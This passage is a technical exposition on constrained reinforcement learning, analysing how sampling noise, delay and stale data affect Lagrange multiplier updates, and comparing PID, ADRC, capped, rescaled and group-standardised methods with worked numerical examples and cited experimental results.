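Off-policy algorithms face this problem most directly. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained video-game characters with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method that normally updates the policy after every step. The multiplier, however, needs the cost of the current policy, which leaves three options:

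- Updating the multiplier from the current policy's data alone gives a single sample per update.
- Freezing the policy until a full batch has come in gives a fresh and less noisy estimate, but it slows learning.
- Reusing a large set of old samples while updating the multiplier often reduces the variance of each estimate, but in preliminary experiments it caused significant overshoot and kept the multipliers from settling.

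As a compromise, Roy and colleagues updated the policy every 200 steps and the multiplier every 2,000 in their smaller environment. They estimated constraint costs from the last 2,000 steps, so each estimate mixed data from about ten policies. One constraint limited the time spent in lava to 1% of steps. Even if all 2,000 steps were independent, an estimate of a 1% rate would have a standard error of 0.22 percentage points, more than a fifth of the limit.

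In their larger environment, they updated the multiplier λ at every step from the last 5,000 steps, with a learning rate of 0.00005 instead of 0.03. Successive batches therefore share 4,999 steps. Each step enters 5,000 consecutive averages with a weight of 1/5,000, so under the plain rule its error contributes as much to λ in total as if it had entered once with full weight. The overlap makes λ change more smoothly but does not reduce the accumulated error.

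On-policy training can also use stale data. Stooke and colleagues ran 104 parallel environments for 128 steps each between policy updates. A 1,000-step episode therefore spanned about eight updates, and its total cost came from about eight different policies. Only about 13 episodes ended between updates, so the cost estimates were noisy as well as slightly out of date.

### Smaller steps, averages and caps

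A smaller η reduces the noise in λ, because the variance is roughly proportional to η when the policy reacts to λ, but it also makes λ respond more slowly. A slow multiplier lets the cost climb far above the limit before the penalty takes effect, and then takes just as long to come down. Stooke and colleagues found that oscillations in cost were larger and longer at low learning rates. Raising the rate made them shrink and eventually disappear, but reward fell.

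Convergence proofs for Lagrangian methods have usually assumed that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues point out that many policies may then violate the constraint before the penalty takes full effect.

Averaging the measured costs over several batches looks like an easy alternative. The common choice is an exponential moving average, which keeps a share α of its previous value and takes the remaining 1 − α from the new batch:

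m ← αm + (1 − α)Ĵ_C

With α = 0.95, the moving average m cuts the standard deviation of independent errors to 16% of its original size, and its data are on average α/(1 − α) = 19 updates old. If m replaces Ĵ_C in the plain multiplier update, however, most of the noise reduction disappears over time. The weights that one batch receives in successive averages add up to one, so its whole error still enters the running sum, spread over later updates. The filter also adds delay.

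A different remedy is to pass the multipliers through a softmax function, which keeps the weights of the reward and all the constraints between 0 and 1 and makes them add up to 1. Roy and colleagues gave an agent an impossible constraint, never to touch the ground, for 7.5 million steps and then replaced it with a feasible one. The multiplier grew without limit and training collapsed, but training stayed stable when they used the softmax. The softmax limits the effect of a running sum that has grown too large, whether from noise or a real violation, but it does not make the sum more accurate.

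### PID control

A PID controller, the most common device for keeping a machine at a set point, combines three signals: the current error, its sum over time and its rate of change. The plain multiplier update uses only the sum. Stooke and colleagues add the other two:

Δ = Ĵ_C − d

∂ = max(0, Ĵ_C − previous Ĵ_C)

I ← max(0, I + Δ)

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

The proportional term K_P Δ responds immediately to a violation and disappears when the violation ends. In the oscillator equation, it adds a positive term to the damping matrix A. The derivative term K_D ∂ raises the multiplier while the cost is rising, even if the cost is still below the limit. The floor in ∂ keeps this term from lowering the multiplier when the cost falls. Setting K_P = K_D = 0 recovers the plain update.

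These terms address delay. In the earlier example with exact measurements, adding K_P = 0.1 to K_I = 0.01 removes the oscillation. The excess cost shrinks by a fifth with each update, from 10 to 8 to 6.4, and never goes below zero.

When measurements are noisy, the same term passes each batch's error directly into the multiplier. Suppose K_P = 0.1, K_I = 0.01 and K_D = 0.01, and the integral is I = 50. The robot's true cost is 25, but the last batch had 6 collisions, the new one has 9 and the next will have 6 again. All three counts are ordinary for this robot.

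| Batch average | Δ | ∂ | I | λ with PID | λ with the plain update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 | 10 | 55 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| 20 | −5 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0.50 |

The derivative is the noisiest of the three signals. It subtracts one batch average from another, so its error has variance 2v. For the robot, that is a standard deviation of 11.2, while the true cost may change by only 1 between updates. The floor in ∂ also adds a bias. If the true cost does not change, the noise alone gives ∂ an average of 4.5. The integral term gradually cancels this bias when the constraint binds, but when it doesn't, the bias helps keep the multiplier above zero.

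Filters reduce this noise but add delay. Stooke and colleagues smoothed the proportional and derivative terms using moving averages with coefficients of 0.95 and 0.9, and measured the change in cost over 15 updates instead of one. A difference over 15 updates has the same noise as a difference over one but, if the cost follows a steady trend, 15 times the signal. However, it measures the trend about seven updates ago, and smoothing adds further delay.

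Smoothing helps these terms more than it helps the integral, because they do not accumulate old errors. In the example, it cuts the proportional term's noise from 0.79 to 0.13. But when the robot takes only 14 updates to reach the budget, a filter whose data are on average 19 updates old is too slow. With a filter that starts at zero, the cost falls to 21.4, close to the 21.1 reached without a proportional term. Stooke and colleagues' experiments ran for about 3,000 updates, so a delay of 19 mattered much less.

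Those experiments used Ray and colleagues' Safety Gym benchmark, with four runs per setting. On a task with a four-legged robot and a cost limit of 50, a proportional term reduced most of the oscillation to the level of the noise for K_I above 0.0001, while reward stayed fairly high for K_I below 0.1. The total violation over training fell in all four environments over the same upper range of K_I. In another task, integral control with K_I = 0.1 held the cost down, but the multiplier λ jumped between extremes and reward was lower. Using K_I = 0.001 with a proportional term kept λ fairly steady, and adding a derivative term removed the remaining overshoot.

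*Saute RL* (2022), however, reports no significant difference between PID and plain multipliers, even after considerable tuning. On a task where a simulated car drives to goals, both earned a reward of 2.91. The average cost during training was 13.7 with PID and 16.7 without it, but the worst 1% of episodes had costs of at least 83 with PID and 64 without it.

### ADRC control

Active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) is an engineering method that treats everything pushing a system off course as a single disturbance, estimates it and cancels it. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies ADRC to the multiplier in two steps.

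They start by replacing the fixed budget with a moving target r, which begins at the current cost and approaches d smoothly. If the cost starts at a value J_0 and is not yet changing, the target is

r(t) = d + (J_0 − d)(1 + ct)e^(−ct)

where c sets the speed. With a starting cost of 60, a budget of 25 and c = 0.1, and with time counted in updates, the target is 50.8 after 10 updates and 26.4 after 50. The algorithm thus permits some violation early on to avoid a sudden jump in the multiplier.

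An observer then estimates the disturbance from measured costs. Once the estimate is written into the control rule, the multiplier becomes

λ = (k_p + ωk_d)(J_C − r) + (k_d + ω)(J̇_C − ṙ) + ωk_p ∫(J_C − r)dt − r̈

Here the designer chooses the gains k_p and k_d, and ω is the observer's gain. Apart from the last term, this is PID control around the moving target. A PID controller already has every signal that the observer supplies. The method differs from PID control in its target and in how ω links the three gains.

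Both features address delay, but their effect on sampling noise is uncertain. The main settings were k_p = 0.1 and k_d = 0.01. Matching the PID baseline's integral gain of 0.01 would require ω = 0.1, which would make the derivative gain 0.11, compared with 0.01 in the baseline. The paper's pseudocode uses k_p instead of k_d in this gain, which would make it 0.2. The algorithm also sets ω from the largest ratio seen between successive changes in the measured cost, and such a ratio can be very large by chance when the change in the denominator is near zero. The filters on the proportional and derivative terms presumably remove some of this noise.

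The paper proves that ADRC estimates disturbances with less error and delay than integral control. In its stability analysis, however, the controller receives the exact J_C, and noise counts as part of the disturbance. The analysis therefore leaves out errors in the measured cost that a high gain passes into the multiplier.

Zhang and colleagues compared the three update rules on four standard algorithms with a cost limit of 25. The table gives the percentage of training during which the cost exceeded the limit.

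| Algorithm | CarPush: plain | PID | ADRC | RacecarGoal: plain | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68 | 62 | 42 | 81 | 72 | 47 |
| TRPO | 55 | 45 | 29 | 64 | 49 | 34 |
| DDPG | 66 | 52 | 47 | 71 | 72 | 68 |
| TD3 | 81 | 70 | 41 | 75 | 73 | 71 |

ADRC exceeded the limit least often in every case, although with DDPG and TD3 on RacecarGoal the differences are smaller than the reported spread. The rates also vary a good deal between sets of runs. TRPO with a plain multiplier exceeded the limit on RacecarGoal 64% of the time in this comparison and 87% in a later test.

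The moving target matters most. With PPO on RacecarGoal, removing it raised the violation rate from 33% to 65%, while removing the adjustment of ω raised it to 54%. The rate for PID was 79%. The paper does not include a PID controller with the same moving target, which would be the natural comparison.

The results also depend on the gains, although ADRC is meant to reduce that dependence. In the same setting, the violation rate was 70% with k_p = 1, 33% with 0.1 and 20% with 0.01. All three rates are lower than the PID baseline's, but the baseline used fixed gains for every task. Higher gains pass on more noise, which may explain the trend, but they also change the response to delay.

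Part of the improvement comes from extra caution. On a swimming task, PPO with ADRC had a final average cost of 16.8, a third below the limit, and PPO with PID had 22.4. The caution reduced the reward only slightly, to 29.4 from PID's 30.1. With TRPO, ADRC had both a lower cost and a higher reward than PID.

### Residual-controlled multipliers

The method of Liu and colleagues is aimed at noise more directly. It separates the multiplier that the algorithm stores, u, from the multiplier that it applies to the decision, μ:

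μ = max(0, u + ρ(Ĵ_C − d))

u ← u + g(μ − u)

The gain g sets what fraction of the residual, μ − u, is added to the stored value u. Older augmented Lagrangian methods, which add a quadratic penalty for violations, set g = 1 and so replace the stored multiplier with μ at each step. With ρ = 0.05, g = 0.2, u = 0.5 and a measured excess of 5, μ is 0.75 and the stored value rises to 0.55, whereas with g = 1 it would rise to 0.75.

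While μ is above zero, the stored value follows the plain update with η = gρ = 0.01, so it accumulates exactly the same noise as that update. The applied multiplier μ adds a proportional term to the stored value, as PID control does.

The floor works differently, but it does not remove the upward bias. The update for the stored value is equivalent to

u ← max((1 − g)u, u + gρ(Ĵ_C − d))

For g up to 1, this value is never lower than the one from the plain update with the same step size, which has zero in place of (1 − g)u. For a fixed policy with some slack, the average stored multiplier would therefore be at least as high as under the plain update. The basic rule reduces noise compared with full replacement, but not compared with a plain update that takes small steps. Liu and colleagues add optional filters and adaptive scaling to handle noisy estimates.

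They report less fluctuation in the multiplier and smaller constraint violations than with standard primal-dual updates. Their tests covered general optimisation problems, energy reserve allocation, pricing and inventory, and fair ranking. None was a reinforcement learning task, where the policy also determines the data for the next estimate.

### A multiplier for every state

Some safety requirements apply in every state, not just on average over an episode. Each state then needs its own multiplier, which a neural network λ_w(x) can supply. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* why such networks oscillate more than a single multiplier. An update near a hazard also raises the penalty in similar states that are safe. When the policy changes and visits other states, training on the new data can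 erase penalties that are still needed elsewhere.

Their method, ALaM, computes a target for each state and trains the network to match it:

target(x) = max(0, λ_w(x) + ρF(x))

F(x) is the critic's prediction of future cost from state x, and the constraint requires F(x) ≤ 0. For example, if λ_w(x) = 0.5, ρ = 0.1 and F(x) = 2, the target is 0.7. The policy's objective also includes a quadratic penalty on violations, weighted by ρ. This penalty takes effect before the multiplier has adjusted. If violations remain large, the algorithm raises ρ up to a fixed maximum.

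The quadratic penalty addresses delay, and training toward a target corrects for how a network distorts gradient steps. Sampling noise remains a concern because the practical version defines F as the expected future cost, which is never negative. The target therefore cannot fall unless the critic mistakenly predicts a negative cost. Wagner and colleagues observed the same problem for a single multiplier with a zero budget. If the critic predicts 0.1 instead of 0 in a safe state, each update adds 0.1ρ to the target, and later measurements of the true cost do not lower it. The algorithm also uses the higher of two critics' predictions, which makes such overestimates more likely.

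The convergence proof assumes that the network can represent every target exactly and that cost is convex in the policy. In their experiments, Zhang, Yang and colleagues report better safety, higher reward and more stable training than existing methods.

### Learned and fixed multipliers

A fixed multiplier has no sampling noise, delay or stale data, so the best fixed value might outperform a learned one. Spoor and colleagues tested this by plotting return and cost against λ for a range of tasks. Return and cost were both highly sensitive to λ, and the plots gave no general rule for choosing the best value.

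The two policies from an earlier example show how sensitive the choice of policy can be to the multiplier λ. One earns a reward of 50 at a cost of 20, and the other earns 60 at a cost of 40. At λ = 0.49 their scores are 40.2 and 40.4, so the higher-cost policy scores better. At λ = 0.51 the scores are 39.8 and 39.6, and the lower-cost policy scores better. Lowering λ from 0.51 to 0.49 doubles the cost, and with η = 0.01 a typical batch error of 7.9 changes λ by 0.08, which is four times that difference. No fixed λ reliably selects the mixture of the two policies that meets a budget of 25 exactly.

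Spoor and colleagues found in their experiments that learned multipliers performed as well as the best fixed value, and sometimes better. They attribute this to training proceeding very differently when λ changes during training. For instance, a multiplier that starts low lets the policy learn the task before the penalty grows. Noise and delay in the multiplier therefore do not necessarily make the final policy worse, although policies may still violate the constraint during training.

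The learned multipliers did oscillate. PID control reduced the oscillation, but it needed careful tuning to perform consistently better across tasks.

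## How the multiplier and sampled costs combine in the policy update

In the policy update, the Lagrange multiplier λ multiplies the estimated cost gradient and therefore its sampling error, even when λ itself is constant and noise-free.

### The variance of the combined gradient

Let ĝ_R and ĝ_C be the estimates of ∇J_R and ∇J_C from one batch, with errors e_R and e_C that average zero. The policy update follows

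ĝ = ĝ_R − λĝ_C

whose error is e_R − λe_C. Expanding the expected square of this error gives

Var(ĝ) = Var(ĝ_R) + λ² Var(ĝ_C) − 2λ Cov(ĝ_R, ĝ_C)

For a policy with many parameters, each term is a sum over the components of the gradient.

Suppose a single parameter θ sets the probability that the delivery robot takes its shortcut to 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0, it takes the shortcut on half its trips. The shortcut adds 10.5 units of reward and raises the collision probability from 0.1 to 0.3. Increasing θ then raises the expected reward at a rate of 2.6 and the expected cost at a rate of 5, and the two effects balance at λ = 0.525. If unrelated delays give each trip's reward a standard deviation of 10, and the true average is subtracted from each return, the gradient estimates from a batch of 30 trips have a variance of 0.83 for reward and 12.5 for cost.

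| λ | True combined gradient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| 2 | −7.4 | 7.1 |
| 10 | −47.4 | 35.4 |

At λ = 0.5, the cost gradient already accounts for 79% of the variance. Reward and cost nearly balance at this value, so the true gradient is close to zero and the update has the correct sign in little more than half of all batches. Raising the multiplier further increases the absolute error and, with a fixed learning rate, the random movements of the policy. The direction does not become less reliable, because the true gradient grows along with the noise.

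The covariance can add to the noise or reduce it. If each collision also delays the parcel and lowers the reward by 10, a batch with more collisions than expected raises the shortcut's estimated cost and lowers its estimated reward. The covariance is then −1.25, which adds 1.25 to the variance at λ = 0.5. When the same behaviour increases both reward and cost, as fast driving may, the errors partly cancel.

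The formula treats λ as fixed while the algorithm collects the batch. Stooke and colleagues, however, update λ from a batch and then use the same batch to update the policy. A batch with many collisions on the shortcut raises both λ and ĝ_C, so their product is too large on average. For the robot at λ = 0.5 and η = 0.01, this bias is 0.1 on a true value of 2.5. An unfiltered proportional term with K_P = 0.1 would add another 1.0 to the bias.

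### How the noise feeds back

Noise in a policy update changes the robot's true cost before the next batch is collected. With a policy learning rate of 0.1, the noise in one update typically changes that cost by about 1 at λ = 0.5 and by about 3.5 at λ = 2. The next batch average has its own standard error of about 7.3, so at λ = 2 the two errors together typically put it about 8.1 away from the cost that an exact update would have produced. The multiplier update uses this average, and a higher multiplier magnifies the error in the next gradient.

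Each update moves the policy only slightly here, but these movements accumulate over many updates. The constraint provides some damping, because λ falls when the policy becomes too cautious. The optimiser also matters. A trust-region method uses a limit on KL divergence to set the length of each step, so multiplying the whole gradient by a constant does not change the step. Adam has a similar effect over time, but it adjusts slowly when λ jumps.

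The multiplier is most likely to become very large when a policy takes a long time to discover how to satisfy the constraint. Roy and colleagues warn that the resulting policy updates can be large enough to destabilise learning. Their warning is about the size of the whole update, so it applies even when the gradient is exact.

### What a cap on the multiplier costs

An upper limit on λ also limits the variance. Montenegro, Papini and colleagues (2024), in *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, derive such a limit by adding a penalty on large multipliers to the Lagrangian. In the notation used so far, with one constraint, their objective is

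L_ω(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d) + (ω/2)λ²

where ω > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. The training procedure still minimises over λ, so the new term discourages high values. The multiplier update becomes

λ ← min(J_max/ω, max(0, λ + η(Ĵ_C − d − ωλ)))

where J_max is the largest possible cost return. For ordinary sample averages, the variance of the policy gradient is then at most of order 1/ω². The variance of the multiplier's own gradient does not depend on ω, because the algorithm knows ωλ exactly.

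The penalty has a price, which follows from the update. The multiplier stops moving when J_C − d = ωλ, so it can stay positive only if the policy remains over budget. If training comes within ε of the optimum, by a measure that covers both the policy and the multiplier, Montenegro and colleagues prove that

expected violation ≤ 4ε + ωλ*

expected loss of reward ≤ ε + (ω/2)λ*²

where λ* is the best multiplier without the penalty. For a robot with J_max = 100 and λ* = 0.5, the table shows the violation that remains possible even when ε is zero.

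| ω | Cap on λ | Standard error of the gradient at the cap | Largest violation at ε = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 354 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 35 | 5 |
| 50 | 2 | 7.1 | 25 |

A penalty strong enough to keep λ below 2 could allow a true cost of 50, twice the budget. A weak penalty allows almost no violation, but its cap on λ is too high to limit the noise much. Weak penalties also slow the guaranteed convergence. With estimated gradients, the number of updates grows as 1/ω³, where ω is the penalty's strength, so halving ω requires eight times as many updates.

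Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, point out that the permitted range always contains the best multiplier for the penalised problem, so the cap itself does not cause the violation. They suggest lowering the budget by the amount of the bound, which restores the original limit but requires some knowledge of λ*.

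A hand-picked cap lacks this protection. If the robot's multiplier can't exceed 0.4, the shortcut's extra cost of 20 only reduces its reward advantage from 10.5 to 2.5. The robot then learns to take the shortcut on every trip, with a true cost of 30, however large the batches are.

### Dividing by 1 + λ

A common alternative leaves λ unlimited and rescales the gradient. Stooke and colleagues divide it by 1 + λ, which gives

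(ĝ_R − λĝ_C) / (1 + λ) = (1 − u)ĝ_R − uĝ_C, with u = λ/(1 + λ)

The weights now add up to one, so the combined standard error cannot exceed the larger of the two separate standard errors. For the robot at λ = 10, it falls from 35.4 to 3.2. SafePO's code does the same with advantages, dividing A_R − λA_C by λ + 1.

For a fixed λ, dividing by 1 + λ does not change which policy is best. It does not make the direction of the update more accurate either, because it shrinks the true gradient by the same factor as the noise, from −47.4 to −4.3 in this case. The division prevents a noisy gradient from causing an enormous step, but the policy learns more slowly from reward, because the reward gradient has a weight of 1/11 at λ = 10.

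The result also depends on the units of cost. If the robot recorded each collision as a cost of 1 instead of 100, the balancing multiplier would be 52.5 instead of 0.525. The original objective would be the same, but the reward gradient's weight would fall from 66% to 2%.

A fluctuating multiplier can do harm even with rescaling. Stooke and colleagues used rescaling in all their experiments, including the run in which fast integral control made λ jump between extremes and reduced reward.

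With one constraint, the softmax used by Roy and colleagues produces the same weights. It gives the constraint a weight of e^z/(e^a + e^z), where z is the learned parameter and a is a constant for the reward. This equals λ/(1 + λ) if λ = e^(z − a). The updates differ because adding a fixed amount to z multiplies λ by a fixed factor.

### Standardising scores within a group

Fine-tuning a large language model often leaves out the critic, because training a second network of similar size takes a lot of compute. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) instead generates several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) adds constraints to this method, with softmax weights λ_R for the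 reward and λ for the cost.

The most direct approach combines reward and cost before standardising. The combined score of sample i is S_i = λ_R R_i − λC_i. Let R̄, C̄ and S̄ be the group means, and σ_R, σ_C and σ_S the group standard deviations. The advantage is then

(S_i − S̄)/σ_S = [λ_R(R_i − R̄) − λ(C_i − C̄)]/σ_S

Let Z_R,i = (R_i − R̄)/σ_R and Z_C,i = (C_i − C̄)/σ_C be the separately standardised reward and cost. Substituting them gives

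A_i = (λ_Rσ_R/σ_S) Z_R,i − (λσ_C/σ_S) Z_C,i

The effective multiplier on the standardised cost is therefore λσ_C/σ_S instead of λ. It varies from group to group, and σ_S itself depends on both weights and on the covariance between reward and cost:

σ_S² = λ_R²σ_R² + λ²σ_C² − 2λ_Rλ Cov(R, C)

Girgis and colleagues avoid this by standardising each part before combining them:

A_i = λ_R Z_R,i − λZ_C,i

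The table compares the two methods for groups of eight delivery trips. Both weights are 0.5, the reward has a standard deviation of 10, and reward and cost are uncorrelated within each group.

| Collisions in the group | Combine first: reward and cost weights | Standardise first: reward and cost weights | Standardise first: price of a collision in units of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 and 0 | 0.50 and 0 | – |
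| 1 | 0.29 and 0.96 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 30 |
| 4 | 0.20 and 0.98 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 20 |

Standardising first keeps the weights on the standardised parts fixed, but in the original units the weight of cost relative to reward becomes λσ_R/(λ_Rσ_C), which depends on the group. Combining first makes a collision offset 100 units of reward in every group that contains one, as the original Lagrangian does. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their remedy does not exactly preserve the original Lagrangian.

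A constrained optimum normally needs the same penalty per unit of cost in every situation. If an extra unit of cost brings more reward in one situation than in another, the policy should shift cost to the situation where it brings more. A penalty that varies with the group's standard deviation can prevent this shift. The multiplier can still bring the average cost to the budget, because its update uses the original costs, but the policy may earn less reward than the budget allows.

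Combining first has a different problem, which is most severe when all the samples in a group have the same reward or the same cost. If every sample earns the same reward, then σ_S = λσ_C, and the effective multiplier is 1 no matter how small λ is. If every sample has the same cost, the reward receives full weight no matter how small λ_R is. Within one group, the shared denominator changes only the length of the update, but when groups have different denominators, it also changes the direction of their summed update.

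Subtracting group means and then dividing by constants shared across all groups would avoid both problems. The paper does not test this option.

### Three experiments

In the first experiment of Girgis and colleagues, an agent crosses a 10 × 10 grid to a goal worth a reward of 1. Lava covers 20% of the tiles, and a battery loses 5% of its charge at each step unless the agent stays in place to recharge. Two constraints set a maximum rate of 1% each for entering lava and for letting the battery fall below 10%. Training used 8,000 updates with eight groups of eight episodes each, repeated with five random seeds.

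Combining first drove both violation rates close to zero early in training and kept them there, even though the learned multipliers were small. The effective multipliers were larger and much noisier. Standardising first let the rates rise toward 1% and gave more consistent learning across seeds. In a separate test with fixed weights, combining first almost eliminated lava visits even with a lava weight of 0.01. Reward ties within groups would explain this over-conservatism, since all eight episodes often earn the same reward when only reaching the goal is rewarded.

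The driving experiment used a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters that plans four seconds of driving. After supervised training, Girgis and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 11,000 scenes in groups of 16. The reward included progress and comfort, and each constraint had a target of 99% compliance. The table gives results on difficult test scenes from NAVSIM-v2, a driving benchmark, and includes PPO-Lagrangian, which uses a critic, for comparison.

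| Method | No at-fault collision | Within drivable area | Progress | Overall, real scenes | Overall, synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.986 | 0.891 | 0.721 | 0.737 | 0.536 |
| Combine first | 0.955 | 0.887 | 0.868 | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Standardise first | 0.957 | 0.928 | 0.796 | 0.774 | 0.516 |

The first three columns of scores are for real scenes. Before fine-tuning, the model's overall scores were 0.651 and 0.444. Standardising first improved compliance with the drivable area and lowered progress, which is the trade-off the constraints are meant to produce. It did not reach the 99% targets for collisions or the drivable area on the real scenes. PPO-Lagrangian did better on collisions, and it had the higher overall score on the synthetic scenes. The driving scores are given without a spread across runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

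In this experiment, combining the reward and costs before standardising enforced a constraint too weakly rather than too strongly. During training, the weight on the drivable-area constraint rose almost to 1 and the reward's weight fell almost to zero, yet compliance stayed below its target and progress remained high. Ties can also explain this result, because when all 16 plans in a group have the same costs, standardising the combined score restores the reward's full weight.

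The mathematics experiment used models of three sizes and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The reward favoured short answers, while the constraints required correct answers, the right format and a valid integer. GDPO, another comparison method, also standardises each part first but uses fixed weights. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on test problems.

| Model parameters | Correctness target | PPO-Lagrangian | GDPO | Combine first | Standardise first |
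|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 75 | 60.4 | 62.9 | 64.0 | 71.2 |
| 3 billion | 90 | 64.2 | 77.0 | 75.1 | 80.2 |
| 7 billion | 95 | 89.1 | 76.8 | 73.1 | 88.7 |

With the largest model, answers averaged fewer than 130 tokens under both GDPO and combining first, compared with 257 under standardising first. The shorter answers apparently came at the expense of correctness. Standardising first with learned weights outperformed both methods at every model size, which suggests that the separate standardisation and the learned weights each help.

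No method met its correctness target on the test problems. Girgis and colleagues report that the methods met their targets on the training problems, and they describe the difference as a small shift. But if combining first with the largest model met its target in training, its correctness must have dropped by about 22 percentage points on the test problems. Such a drop would reflect poor generalisation to new problems more than noise in the multiplier (a later section covers tests on held-out data).

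### Groups without violations

Wrong answers are common in the mathematics experiment, so many groups contain both correct and incorrect answers. Standardising first may work less well when violations are rare. If 1% of samples violate the constraint, the probability that a group of eight contains no violation is 0.99⁸, or 92%. Every cost in such a group is zero, so that group's costs contribute nothing to the policy gradient. A group would need 69 samples to have an even chance of containing a violation.

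When a group of eight contains a violation, it almost always contains exactly one. With a cost of 1 for a violation, the group's standard deviation is √(1/8 × 7/8) = 0.33. The violating sample has a standardised cost of 0.875/0.33 = 2.65, and the other seven have −0.38 each. In a group with four violations, the standardised costs are only +1 and −1. Standardising therefore gives a violation more weight when it is rare in its group, and the update strongly discourages every action in the violating sample, including those unrelated to the violation.

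Nearly every informative group has one violation, so dividing by 0.33 multiplies almost all the cost contributions by the same factor of three. This does not make the estimate more informative, because its relative variance stays of order 1/(pN), as for raw costs, where p is the violation rate and N is the number of samples in a batch.

The grid experiment falls in this range. If its 1% target refers to episodes, a policy that exactly meets the target has no lava violations in 53% of its batches of 64. When a batch contains no violations of either kind, the multipliers can influence the policy only by reducing the weight on reward. This can slow a drift toward risky behaviour, but it provides no information about which actions are risky.

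A group in which every sample violates the constraint also has a standard deviation of zero, so the policy gets no cost signal from it, even though the measured violations push the multiplier up. If the constraint is impossible to satisfy, its softmax weight can approach 1, leaving almost no weight for the other constraints. Girgis and colleagues list stalled progress on other constraints as a limitation.

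Costs that vary smoothly avoid exact ties, but standardising them can magnify trivial differences. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses separate standardisation for robot arms, with groups of 16 and a learned model that predicts the probability of contact with an obstacle. Each trajectory's cost is the average of its 16 highest predicted probabilities, and the budget is 0.2. The method adds a small constant to each standard deviation to prevent division by zero. Unless that constant is large enough, a group with costs between 0.001 and 0.003 gets nearly the same standardised costs as one with costs between 0.1 and 0.3. Errors in the contact model could then determine which trajectories the policy learns to avoid, until the multiplier falls to zero.

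A minimum value for the denominator limits this effect. Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control*, divide by the larger of the group's standard deviation and a floor:

floor = c × (average absolute return in the group) + ν

Here c and ν are positive constants. The paper applies the formula to returns that already include the penalties, but the same formula could apply to costs alone. With c = 0.1 and ν = 0.01, the group with costs between 0.001 and 0.003 would have a floor of about 0.01, and its standardised costs would be at most about 0.1 in size. For a group of eight with one violation, the floor would be 0.02, well below the standard deviation of 0.33, so the violation would keep its standardised cost of 2.65.

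## Ways to reduce the variance of cost estimates

A larger batch reduces every sampling error, but halving an error takes four times as many episodes. Other methods need fewer episodes because they extract more information from each one or change which ones the learner collects. Most of these methods make only one quantity less noisy. For example, a less noisy cost gradient leaves the batch average Ĵ_C as noisy as before, and the multiplier update still uses that average.

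### Baselines

The simplest estimate of the cost gradient multiplies ∇log π_θ(a | s) by the cost that followed the action. A baseline is a number b(s) that the algorithm subtracts from that cost. It does not change the average of the estimate, as long as it depends only on the state:

E[∇log π_θ(a | s) · b(s)] = b(s) Σ_a π_θ(a | s) ∇log π_θ(a | s) = b(s) ∇ Σ_a π_θ(a | s) = 0

The second step uses the identity π∇log π = ∇π. The last step holds because the action probabilities always add up to 1.

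The delivery robot from the earlier example takes its shortcut on half its trips. Its collision probability is 0.3 on the shortcut and 0.1 on the main route, and ∇log π is 0.5 for the shortcut and −0.5 for the main route. The table compares three estimates of the cost gradient from 30 trips.

| Factor that multiplies ∇log π | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the trip, G | 5 | 15.8 |
| G minus the average cost of 20 | 5 | 12.5 |
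| Exact cost advantage | 5 | 0 |

The baseline cuts the variance by about a fifth. Most of the remaining variance comes from whether a collision happens, which no baseline can predict. An exact critic would remove that noise too, because it gives the shortcut an advantage of 10 and the main route an advantage of −10, so every trip contributes exactly 5.

Baselines help least when costs are rare. If an episode has a fixed cost with probability p and no cost otherwise, subtracting the average reduces the mean square of the cost by a fraction p. The reduction is 20% for this robot, but 0.1% for a collision that happens once in a thousand trips. For a cost that every trip has, such as energy use with a mean of 100 units and a standard deviation of 10, the reduction is 99%.

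### Generalised advantage estimation

A real critic has to learn its values from noisy costs, and its errors become bias in the gradient. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) controls how far the gradient relies on the critic. It starts from the critic's one-step errors,

δ_t = c_t + γV̂_C(s_{t+1}) − V̂_C(s_t)

which are positive when a step turns out worse than the critic predicted. The estimated cost advantage is a weighted sum of these errors:

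Â_t = δ_t + γκ δ_{t+1} + (γκ)² δ_{t+2} + …

The parameter κ lies between 0 and 1. Most papers call it λ, but it is unrelated to the Lagrange multiplier. At κ = 1, the critic's predictions for later states cancel, which leaves the sampled discounted cost minus V̂_C(s_t). The critic is then only a baseline, so its errors cause no bias. At κ = 0, the estimate uses one step of sampled cost and the critic's prediction for all later costs.

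If the critic is exact and all the one-step errors have the same variance, the variance of Â_t is 1/(1 − γ²κ²) times that of a single error. The table uses γ = 0.99. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026), a paper on learning costs from sparse labels, uses the same γ with κ = 0.95.

| κ | Variance relative to κ = 0 | Weight of an unexpected cost 50 steps later |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 8.7 | 4.7% |
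| 1 | 50 | 60.5% |

Lowering κ from 1 to 0.95 removes about five sixths of the variance, but it also weakens the link between an action and its delayed consequences. If an action leads to a collision 50 steps later and the critic predicts no danger in between, the collision counts against the action only about a thirteenth as much as it would at κ = 1. This may be one reason why the version with sampled returns was safer than the version with GAE in Wagner and colleagues' experiments.

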